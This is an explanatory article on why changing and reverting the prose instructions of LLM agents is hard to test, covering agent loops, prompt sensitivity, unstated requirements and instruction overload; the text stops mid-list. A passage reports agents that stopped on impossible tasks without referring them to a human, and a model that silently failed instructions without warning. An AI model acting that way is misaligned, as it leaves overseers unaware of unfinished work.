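# Changing and reverting the written instructions of LLM agents: why behaviour is hard to test and hard to restore

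## What are an agent's written instructions, and what does it mean to version them?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues it. An agent is an LLM run in a loop. It reads instructions, calls tools such as a file editor or a payment system, sees the results, and repeats until it stops. Developers steer agents largely through instructions in ordinary prose. A shop that wants its support agent to check an order before paying out money will usually write a sentence telling it to, whereas older software would have needed code.

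Because an agent's instructions are text, developers can keep them in the same version control systems as their code, compare each version with the last, and restore an old version when a new one works poorly, a step programmers call rollback. How much of the agent's earlier behaviour restoring the old text brings back depends on what else goes into a run.

### The agent loop and the text that enters it

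*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a first-hand description of one example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a single long input called the prompt. The model answers with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message and no further request. Each prompt normally contains all of the previous one, so an instruction included at the start stays in the model's input. When the text grows too long for the context window (the most a model can handle in one call), the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

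Several parties write the instructions a model reads. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) distinguishes six "instruction surfaces". The platform's maker writes the harness defaults, which users usually cannot edit. The application's developer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. Tool authors write tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to use it. Skill descriptions do the same for reusable packages of instructions that the agent loads when needed. Project maintainers write instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which are kept with the project's code. The user writes the request.

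The user's prompt is a small part of what a coding agent first sends to its model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents and intercepted the first request that each sent to its main model. In the latest release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tool definitions took up 57,346 of the 74,078 characters (77%) and the system prompt 13%. One tool's description was longer than all the agent's other instruction text combined. The user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request in every agent, but the researchers' test prompt was only 21 characters long. A more realistic prompt of 500 characters would still be under 1% of what Claude Code sent.

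This text does not determine what the model does in the way that code determines what a computer does. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md with a preface stating that its instructions override any default behaviour. Yet Anthropic's documentation describes the same file as context, "not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of the model's output, a developer has to add a hook, which is ordinary code that runs before the tool does.

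### Behaviour as a distribution

At each position in its output, an LLM assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software that runs it draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the input for the next draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely tokens. Two runs from an identical prompt can therefore diverge at any word. In an agent, the difference can affect later steps, because a different tool call may return a different result, which is then included in the prompts that follow.

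The full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run is a trajectory. Let h stand for the text in the prompt at a given step, y for the model's output and o for the result that a tool returns. The probability of one particular trajectory is then a product with a pair of factors for each step:

P(trajectory) = p(y₁ | h₁) · q(o₁ | h₁, y₁) · p(y₂ | h₂) · q(o₂ | h₂, y₂) · …

The factors p come from the model and the factors q from the world outside it, where the same order lookup may succeed one day and time out the next. Editing the standing instructions changes h₁, and because later prompts include the earlier text, the edit can change every p in the product.

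An agent's "behaviour" means this whole distribution over trajectories, not any single output. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after a change, likewise treats a run as one sample from a distribution that the agent and the input together determine. Small shifts in the distribution can matter a good deal. Suppose a support agent makes twenty decisions in a typical case and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes about 82% of cases without a mistake. If an edit lowers its accuracy to 98% per decision, that figure falls to about 67%, but a developer who tried one case before the edit and one after could easily see two good results.

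### What a configuration consists of

Bhardwaj defines an agent as a tuple of four parts:

- the prompt;
- the set of tools;
- the model, including its version, temperature and other sampling settings; and
- the orchestration logic, which governs how the agent moves from step to step.

This is enough for a test bench, where the tester can start every run from the same state. A deployed agent needs two more entries, its memory and its environment. Claude Code, for example, writes itself notes based on users' corrections and loads them at the start of every conversation. The environment supplies the tool results and also some of the prompt. Codex, for instance, inserts the current working directory before the user's message.

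A configuration has six parts: text, tools, model snapshot, harness, memory and environment. A model snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model, as opposed to a name whose underlying model may change. A repository that holds an agent's instructions records some of these parts much more fully than others.

| Part | In a refund agent | What a repository of text typically records |
|---|---|---|
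| Text | System prompt, instruction files | Full wording of whatever the team wrote itself |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment | Definitions kept in the project, but not those from outside servers |
| Model snapshot | A dated model and its sampling settings | A model name, and settings if the team stores them with the text |
| Harness | The loop, history handling, default instructions | A version number, if the team fixes one |
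| Memory | Notes from earlier cases | Usually nothing |
| Environment | Order database, today's date | Nothing |

Changes in the lower rows, and in outside tools, happen without any edit by the team. Bolin notes that servers which supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, can change their list of tools mid-conversation. Harnesses change too, and Paixão and colleagues found that 29% of new releases changed the instructions or the tools. In release 2.1.69, Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool that searches for tools, and its opening request shrank from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. A user whose software updated automatically had an agent with different tools for that day, with no edit to their own CLAUDE.md that could explain it.

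### What version control does for prose

A version-control system such as Git stores each saved state of a file with its author, date and a short message, and shows the lines that differ between any two states. Many teams keep their prompts there with their code. Others use a prompt registry, a service from which the running application fetches its prompts. Langfuse's *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts* describes a typical one. Every save creates a new version that nobody can edit afterwards. Labels point to versions, and the application fetches the version labelled "production". Someone releases version 7 by moving the label to it, and can roll back by returning the label to version 6. By default, running applications switch to the newly labelled version within about a minute.

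Langfuse also lets a team store the model name, temperature and tool definitions with each version, so the version records more of the tuple. But the text of a version can still change. A prompt can include a shared paragraph by referring to that paragraph's "production" label, and when somebody moves the label, every prompt that includes the paragraph this way changes but keeps its version number. Referring to a numbered version of the paragraph avoids this.

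Ordinary deterministic code returns the same output for the same input as long as its libraries, settings and data stay the same. Under those conditions, restoring an old program restores all its old answers, including those nobody tested, although it does not recall emails already sent or undo changes to a database. Restoring an agent's old text restores only one of the six entries. Even if a team managed to restore all six, it would get back the old distribution of answers, and the same input could still produce a different answer.

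A short example shows what a text difference can and cannot reveal. Suppose that a shop's refund agent has a system prompt of four lines, and that a developer edits the third because customers have complained about slow replies. Version control displays the edit like this, with a minus sign for the old line and a plus sign for the new:

```
  You answer refund requests for an online shop.
  Look up the order before you decide anything.
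- Refund any order delivered in the last 30 days.
+ Refund any order delivered in the last 30 days without delay.
  Pass cases you are unsure of to a human colleague.
```

A reviewer can see that the developer added two words, and can look up who did it, when, and with what explanation, but this does not show whether the agent will now sometimes skip the lookup or pass fewer doubtful cases to a colleague. The rules for both are on lines that the display marks as unchanged. In a conventional program, the reviewer could trace which other parts use the altered line. That is not possible here, because the model takes in all four lines together at every step. The display also omits the description of the refund tool, which might already contain an instruction for or against speed. It does not show which model is used either, and the same two words could have a large effect on one model and none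 on another.

### How developers maintain their prompts

The first large study of how prompts change, *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), dates from before agents were common. It traced 1,262 prompt changes up to August 2024 in 243 GitHub repositories, all Python projects with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity. Most of the prompts were templates inside an application's code. Additions made up 30.1% of the edits, changes of meaning 25.5%, rephrasings 17.4% and removals only 8.8%.

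Prompt changes were poorly documented. Of 931 commits (saved sets of changes), 204 (21.9%) mentioned in their message that a prompt had changed. Of those, 142 said only something like "Update prompts", so 62 commits, under 7% of the total, gave any specifics about the edit.

The researchers also looked for edits that had made a prompt internally inconsistent. A language model flagged 205 candidates, and two of the researchers confirmed 15. In one, a developer had changed an instruction so that code would be produced in chunks of 150 lines, but left a later instruction to produce the next 400. Only 15 of the 1,262 edits were confirmed as inconsistent, but the researchers manually checked only those the model had flagged, so the true number may be higher.

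They tried to compare behaviour before and after an edit in 101 projects with documented prompt changes, but could run only seven. The rest lacked suitable test cases or example inputs, and many prompts included values that existed only while the program was running. In four of the seven, the output changed as the developer had intended, in two it did not change, and in one it changed in some other way. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits go wrong, but the 94 that could not be run suggest that few of these teams had the means to check an edit at all. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, May 2025) suggests that checking is also limited for prompts used in daily programming work, since 68% of the 74 software professionals it surveyed stopped refining a prompt once the output seemed "good enough".

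*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files for coding agents and found that between 59% and 67%, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit. In a sample of 100 later commits, 92 changed the instructions themselves and not just the layout. Some of these edits were tiny, such as correcting the command "pnpm setup" to "pnpm run setup". *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reported that 40.4% of the files whose history it analysed had a single recorded modification, and that the typical file had one maintainer. The two results are reasonably consistent, since both suggest that most files are edited repeatedly while a large minority are hardly edited at all. Files in older formats may change even less. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a finding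 by Sun and colleagues that most rule files for the Cursor editor never changed after they were introduced.

Files that do change mostly grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a median of 57 words added per commit to CLAUDE.md files and fewer than 15 deleted, and Shanto and colleagues counted more headings added than deleted in all 16 categories of content. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) calls this pattern "catastrophic remembering", in which occasional failures prompt new instructions and the old ones stay. Instructions appear to be easier to remove later if the reasons for them are written down, but those reasons are often missing even where professionals maintain the text. Paixão and colleagues traced instruction changes in the four open-source agents in their sample to 496 pull requests and stand-alone commits. Just 48% of these explained why the instructions had changed,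 and another 42% explained only the accompanying code change.

The author name in Git can be equally uninformative, because it may belong to someone who saved the instruction file without writing or reviewing it. Many agents offer a command that inspects a project and drafts the file, and *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists failing to review that draft among common mistakes.

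Projects that use several agents often keep several instruction files, which can diverge. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository, and judged that 62 pairs (16.1%) would lead an agent to act differently depending on which section it read. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, one file specified the formatting tool Prettier and another specified Biome. Some of the differences may be deliberate, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of their projects.

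An instruction file can also become wrong without being edited. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* gives the example of a line that tells the agent to use the print() function for progress messages. The line is worded as a command, but it records how the code looked when someone wrote it. If the project later adopts another method, the instruction becomes false, and the file's history shows no change.

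## Why can a small change of wording change what an agent does?

The developer added the words "without delay" to the refund prompt to speed up replies, but they could also lead the agent to skip an order lookup. This can happen because every word of the prompt affects each word the model produces, and the agent loop feeds the result of one choice into the next.

### From a changed word to a changed choice

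An LLM represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. An edit therefore also changes the vectors of the unedited text that follows it. In the refund prompt, the line about passing doubtful cases to a colleague comes after the edited line, so the model computes different vectors for it even though its wording hasn't changed. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

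The software then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose that at some point only two continuations are plausible, one that starts an order lookup and one that starts a refund, and that the lookup's logit is higher by g. At a temperature of 1, the probability of a lookup is:

P(lookup) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A small edit has the most effect when the model's options are nearly tied. If g is +0.2, the model starts with a lookup about 55% of the time, and an edit that moves g to −0.2 lowers that to about 45%. When the model strongly favours one option, the same shift has much less effect. Moving g from 4.0 to 3.6 lowers the probability only from 98.2% to 97.3%.

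Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. The software then always picks the token with the highest logit, which removes most of the randomness between runs but makes the choice more sensitive to wording when tokens nearly tie. The agent looks up the order every time when g is +0.2 and never when g is −0.2.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation of why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different logits. Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal vectors for the two prompts at some layer, and let y be a possible next token. If the vectors are close together, then approximately:

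|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how quickly the log probability of y changes as the vector moves, and the last factor is the distance between the two vectors. Liu and Chu found that prompts with the same meaning move further apart from layer to layer, whereas image classifiers tend to bring pictures of the same object closer together. In Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, the distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, and the product of the two factors grew too.

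This is only an upper limit, since vectors can move a long way in a direction that barely affects y. But when the researchers forced the two vectors to be equal at one layer, sensitivity fell, which suggests that the distance matters. They also found that typing errors moved the vectors further than synonyms did, probably because a misspelt word breaks into different tokens. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt may therefore not be harmless. The analysis covers only a single next token in models of up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it does not describe a whole agent run.

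### How the agent loop enlarges a small difference

If the refund agent skips the lookup, the delivery date is missing from every later prompt, and the model may approve a refund it would otherwise have refused.

The longer an agent runs, the more likely a small edit is to change its trajectory. Suppose an edit has a 2% chance of changing the agent's action at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that the trajectory is still the same after n steps is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that it has changed is about 18% after 10 steps and 55% after 40. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent. They also do not measure the chance of a worse outcome, because many different trajectories lead to the same final result.

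*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that wording can affect whether a model uses a tool. The researchers gave six open models questions in five subjects, with five wordings of each question and tools that returned the same report whatever the wording. One question asked how many heavy atoms a molecule contained. Qwen3-8B called the atom-counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose, reached its token limit without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's report directly into the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

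The same pattern held across the 504 molecule questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how much the gap between their accuracies changed across the five wordings. The median change was 17 percentage points when the models had to call the tool and 2 points when the report was already in the prompt. Repeating such tests unchanged moved the figure for any pair by less than 2 points, so randomness between runs does not explain the difference.

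Accuracy in these tests depends on how often a model calls the tool. If c is the share of runs with a call, a₁ the accuracy of those runs and a₀ the accuracy of the rest, then:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls a tool and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If a rewording lowers the share of runs in which it calls the tool from 90% to 60%, its accuracy falls from about 93% to 79%, even though it uses the tool's results as well as before. In the molecule tests, under every wording, models were right in 97% to 100% of the runs in which they called a tool.

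Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then changed other parts of the set-up. The table shows the percentage-point difference between each model's highest and lowest share of runs with a tool call across the five wordings.

| Set-up (molecule questions) | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool description, calls written as plain text | 43 | 27 | 22 |
| Request for a bare answer removed | 35 | 21 | 8 |
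| First answer refused if the model had called no tool | 1 | 14 | 21 |
| Different tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Model's own tool-calling format | 0 | not tested | 0 |

Rewriting the tool description almost eliminated the effect of rewording the question, but a third description left all three differences above 10 points. So the effect of a rewording can depend on text elsewhere in the configuration, which the person making the edit may not have looked at.

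Using the model's own tool-calling format, as most commercial agents do, removed the effect for molecules but not for every task. On questions about financial tables, where the tools supplied only intermediate values, Mistral-Small-24B still called a tool in 28% to 90% of runs, depending on the wording.

### Randomness, rewording and changes of meaning

Part of the effect in those tests came from what the wordings asked for. One told the model to respond with only the letter of the answer, which a model could take as an instruction not to call a tool first. On questions about graphs (networks of connected points), the share of runs in which Llama-3.1-8B called a tool varied by 69 percentage points across the five wordings, but by 9 without the requests for a bare answer.

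Studies of "prompt sensitivity" often mix three comparisons that have different implications for a developer:

| Comparison | What differs | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical runs | Random draws and conditions outside the text | The same prompt and the same case, run twice |
| Rewording | The words, but not what they require | "delivered in the last 30 days" becomes "that arrived within the past 30 days" |
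| Change of meaning | What the text requires | "without delay" added to the refund rule |

An agent can behave differently across identical runs, so a rewording has an effect only if it shifts behaviour by more than those runs differ from each other. Ideally, a rewording that keeps the same meaning would have no effect. A change of meaning should alter behaviour, but it may also alter something the developer wanted to keep.

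Testing a model repeatedly with one prompt can fail to show how sensitive it is to wording. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked each to pick the 20 most promising, with ten runs per prompt at temperature zero. Each model gave nearly the same list every time it received the same prompt. But when the lists for two similar prompts were compared, GPT-5.2's had 17 genes in common, Gemini 3's had three, and Claude Opus 4.5's had all 20.

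Consistency across repeats is therefore no evidence of consistency across prompts. But the two prompts, which Riasat presents as wording variants, gave different instructions. One was to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with its statistical significance, and the other was to rank mainly by size and use significance only for ties. A model that followed both instructions could well produce different lists, so Gemini's change is not necessarily a fault. Claude's identical lists may even be a fault, unless both criteria happen to select the same genes.

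Deliberately changing a prompt's meaning can have large effects on recent models. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared system prompts that encouraged tool use, stayed neutral or stressed safety. GPT-5.2's rate of safe behaviour in its tool calls ranged from 16% to 73% across these prompts, and the rates for the other five models varied by 29 to 45 percentage points. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), which gave agents impossible tasks, Anthropic's model Fable usually referred the problem to a human and then stopped. With an explicit instruction to stop if the tests were logically flawed, it more often stopped without referring the problem to anyone, although both prompts offered the same seven actions, including referral. A developer who added such an instruction to prevent wasted work could lose the referrals even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

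### How sensitive are models to rewording?

The best-known early measurements concern formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing features such as capital letters, spacing, numbering, and whether a colon or a line break followed a label. They tried ten layouts per task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted in larger models and with more worked examples in the prompt. A layout that helped one model often did not help another.

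These tests mostly compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted answers, rather than scoring what it wrote, and counted a success if the correct answer ranked highest. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring of this kind produces much of the reported sensitivity. For example, a model might answer "B" under one template and "The correct option is B" under another. A scorer that looks for "B" at the very start can mark the second answer wrong.

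To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each and no random sampling. They scored the answers by the usual rules where these existed, and also had a second LLM judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points under the usual rules and 0.5 with the LLM judge. The ranking of four open models was also more stable with the LLM judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A good scorer does not have to be an LLM, since results on a mathematics benchmark varied little across templates with either method when the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions.

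This is strong evidence that average accuracy is less sensitive to wording than the 2023 figures suggest, but individual answers are less stable than the averages. For 50 questions from each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's answers under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Such changes can cancel out in an average but still affect a customer whose refund depends on one answer.

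Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results partly support the criticism. When they read each answer from a dedicated answer line instead of from the probabilities of the first token, the median effect of wording on graph questions fell from 25 points to 5. This change in scoring made almost no difference on molecule and music questions. Scoring also cannot explain the missing tool calls, because the record of a run shows whether the model made a call.

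Some sensitivity remained in a much larger test with an LLM judge. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and collected one answer per version from Qwen-plus. Scores varied between versions, but less for instructions with higher average scores. However, some variants added unrelated background or made the request vaguer, which goes beyond rewording, and one answer per version is too few to separate the effect of wording from chance. Higher-scoring instructions may also have varied less partly because scores near the maximum of 100 have little room to vary.

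### Rewording in multi-step agents

Sclar, Hua and Xie and their colleagues all tested single answers without tools. For agents, the evidence is more recent and covers fewer models.

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest losses. It tested agents on 6,554 paraphrases of 226 goals in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent opens drawers and moves objects. Success rates fell by 21% to 52% relative to the original wording, mostly because of synonyms for objects. Changing "book" to "novel" often made the agent fail, while changing it to "hardcover book" had little effect.

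The agents generally knew the synonyms. Given a full list of the objects, models with 7 billion parameters matched the synonym to the right object nearly 80% of the time. During a run, agents trained on the task took the object they had found in over 90% of cases when the goal used its original name, but in only 20% to 56% when it used a synonym. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent not yet having seen every object. If the goal asks for a novel and the agent finds a book, an object labelled "novel" could still be in an unopened drawer. When the researchers added software that replaced the synonym with the most likely label, success on these goals rose by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points. The size of the effect is probably specific to this setting, because the worst-affected agents had trained on a few fixed sentence patterns and the rewording was inexact ("novel" is narrower than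 "book").

Success in ALFWorld also fell when the goal was phrased indirectly, as a question or a hint, such as a remark that the side table was missing a book. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that indirect requests were the most consistently harmful variation for email agents, which failed mainly by leaving out actions. However, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a simulated benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which paraphrased requests were among the disturbances that tool-using agents withstood best.

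Rewording a prompt can change how often an agent behaves in a certain way while the broad patterns of its behaviour stay the same. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed agents in folders of simulated public-service records and gave them open instructions such as "Do what you want." They then tried four rewordings on two small models in four settings, with ten runs for each combination. Any files that Llama-3.1-8B left at the end of a run were generic filler, and Qwen2.5-7B never wrote filler under any wording. Yet the share of runs in which Llama produced something ranged from 30% to 100%. In the education setting, 60% of Qwen's runs under the original prompt included a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with none under one rewording and all under another.

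Not all of these swings can be attributed to wording. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one of their tests with the same prompt, Llama's share of productive runs went from 53% to 100%, about as large a change as the rewordings had caused. With 15 runs each time, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so something other than the prompt may have changed. Open-ended instructions may also exaggerate the effect of wording, because they leave the model many almost equally likely options.

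These three teams tested rewordings on open models with at most 72 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models behind leading commercial agents in late 2026. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to wording. In the molecule tests, Qwen3 models with 14 billion or more parameters called the tool under almost every wording, while the 4- and 8-billion versions did not. But the largest model, the older Qwen2.5-72B, varied the most. It called a tool in at most 3% of runs when the prompt asked for the answer alone and in at least 61% under each of the other wordings.

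## What happens to requirements that the text omits, crowds together or contradicts?

None of the four lines in the refund agent's prompt has ever required it to say when the money will arrive. Customers may get this information in every reply anyway, because models often include it by default. The words "without delay" or a new version of the model might shorten the replies enough to leave it out.

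Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it leaves out an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The model's defaults then determine which one occurs.

### Requirements that no line states

Yang and colleagues measured how models treat unstated requirements when giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They collected possible requirements from published prompts, an LLM's suggestions about what could go wrong, and an LLM's analysis of weak answers. Three people marked the ones they thought important for each task. The final list had 60 requirements, 20 per task, such as mentioning visa rules or making a product description easy to skim.

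Each requirement had a validator, either a short program or an LLM following a written plan. A human annotator checked 1,095 verdicts and agreed with the LLM validators 95.6% of the time on average. The researchers then built prompts that each listed 10 of a task's 20 requirements. Every requirement appeared in half of the prompts, so they could compare how often a model met it with and without being told to.

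Across GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, leaving out a requirement lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. Models did this in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, but in 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather. For requirements taken from published prompts, the figure was 65.2%, which suggests that much of what developers write in prompts is what these models do anyway.

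These defaults were less stable than stated instructions. Changing which other requirements a prompt listed was enough to change how often a model met an unstated one. The standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When the researchers excluded requirements that conflicted with others, the contrast was greater, at 0.8 points for stated requirements and more than 7 for unstated ones. Editing one line of a prompt can therefore change a behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention.

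A model update can do the same. Yang and colleagues ran their prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be "skimmable" and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A team that requested the model by its general name instead of specifying a dated snapshot could have seen both declines without editing its prompt.

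All of these models are now old. The researchers found the same pattern in two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning. They also report that it held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model has been superseded too.

More recent evidence shows that defaults still matter. Huang and colleagues ran coding tasks with particular rules withheld to see what models usually did without them, then labelled many of the rules as matching or opposing that default. They then tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with the rules in place. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on the rules that opposed the default than it did overall. An LLM judge took part in most of the scoring, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of 116 verdicts. But the gap also appeared for all 12 models when only programs did the scoring, so its direction doesn't depend on the judge.

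Agents therefore sometimes appear to obey a written rule when they would have behaved the same way without it. Even if an agent follows the rule in every test, the developer can't tell whether the rule has any effect without also running the tests with it removed (an ablation).

Finding a requirement that is missing from the prompt is harder, since nothing in the text points to it. Developers usually notice one when they read an answer that violates it. Yang and colleagues estimate how many answers someone would have to read. Let p be the chance that a given answer reveals the problem:

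p = P(requirement applies) × P(model violates it) × P(reader notices)

The number of answers needed to find the problem with probability s is then:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer notices every violation. Then each answer has a 10% chance of revealing the problem (p = 0.1), and the developer has to read 29 answers for a 95% chance of finding it. If the developer notices only half of the violations, the number rises to 59. The developer would have to repeat this work after every change to the prompt or the model.

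Running the same request many times may not reveal the gap either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on underspecified versions of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. For 50.3% to 73.0% of these tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs that the model wrote did the same thing. The model had settled on one interpretation, not always the intended one, so comparing its programs would not have shown that the description allowed others.

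### How many instructions can a model follow at once?

Writing down every requirement avoids omissions, but it can make models less likely to meet each one. Yang and colleagues increased the number of requirements in each prompt. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one, but with 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Compliance fell unevenly, dropping by more than 5 points for 37.5% of requirements. Some of these clearly conflicted with others. For example, when the prompt asked for an explanation accessible to beginners, the model was up to 41.1 points less likely to describe error handling or software libraries. In 11.4% of all pairs of requirements, stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than 5 points.

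Other large losses had no obvious cause. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to a limited ability to follow many instructions, but the code-explanation task's 500-word limit may also have contributed by leaving too little room for every requirement. Length limits can harm agents unexpectedly too. Anthropic found that a word limit made Claude Code worse, although the limit had passed weeks of testing.

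Newer models also follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 instructions from a pool of 22, such as "use at least three bullets" or "mention a year", and used a program to check whether each was followed. With one instruction, all three models tested followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

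These figures overstate the limits of the models, because some of the instructions conflict. An answer can't have at most 50 words and at least 150, and an answer in JSON, a strict data format, can't contain the headings that other instructions required. Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 were impossible to satisfy, nine of them because of JSON. A prompt with 20 of the 22 instructions almost always included several such pairs, so no model could have scored 100%. In one case with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and so failed four of the other instructions. It returned no error or warning, so a developer who checked only the JSON would have counted the answer as a success.

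Anand and Chattaraj report that even among compatible pairs, about 12% failed significantly more often than expected, although this figure lies just outside their own 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested more rules and used a stricter measure. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned particular words, and an essay counted as a success only if it followed every rule. With 80 rules, no model succeeded in more than 2% of its essays.

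Small error rates compound across rules, as they did across the support agent's twenty decisions. The last column of the table gives the accuracy per rule that would produce Eliav's results for Claude Sonnet 5 if the rules were independent. For n rules, this is the nth root of the share of fully compliant answers.

| Number of rules | Answers that followed all of them | Implied accuracy per rule |
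|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | cannot be estimated |

If accuracy per rule had stayed at 99.4%, about 77% of the answers with 40 rules would have complied with every rule, but only 23.8% did. So the model got worse at following each rule, and a decline of about 3 points per rule compounded across 40 rules into a large drop in full compliance. The estimate may understate the decline, because the hardest rules made up half of the shortest lists but only an eighth of those with 40.

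*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews other work with similar results. In a 2025 test called IFScale, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when told to use 500 of them. In AgentIF, which uses instructions from real agent applications, the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. Kutomanov also cites a warning from Harada and colleagues about how answers are scored. For prompts with ten instructions, an LLM judge rated 65.7% of answers as fully compliant, while a program found that only 21.3% were.

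A long instruction file does not necessarily overload an agent. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The project's CLAUDE.md told the agent to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Lengthening the file from 25 lines to 500 had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the comment, and neither did moving the instruction within the file.

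The two kinds of result are compatible. In the tests by Eliav and by Anand and Chattaraj, every rule applied to the same short answer, whereas most lines of an instruction file are irrelevant to any given function. McMillan also measured only one simple and unusual rule, which may be easier to follow than most. The task affected compliance more than the file did, with a gap of 26.2 points between two of the five tasks. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds of the comment about 5.6% lower for each further function. However, the decline was uneven, and McMillan had not planned to look for it.

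### Instructions that contradict each other

As prompts grow, their authors can also add instructions that contradict older ones. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, describes a tool that looks for such problems in the text without running the agent, much as programmers use static analysis to find faults in code. It first splits a prompt into blocks and labels each with its topic, the situations it covers, and whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs. It then compares pairs of blocks using five rules, which look for:

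- a command and a prohibition that cover the same action;
- two blocks that restate the same constraint in different words;
- unclear priority between instructions;
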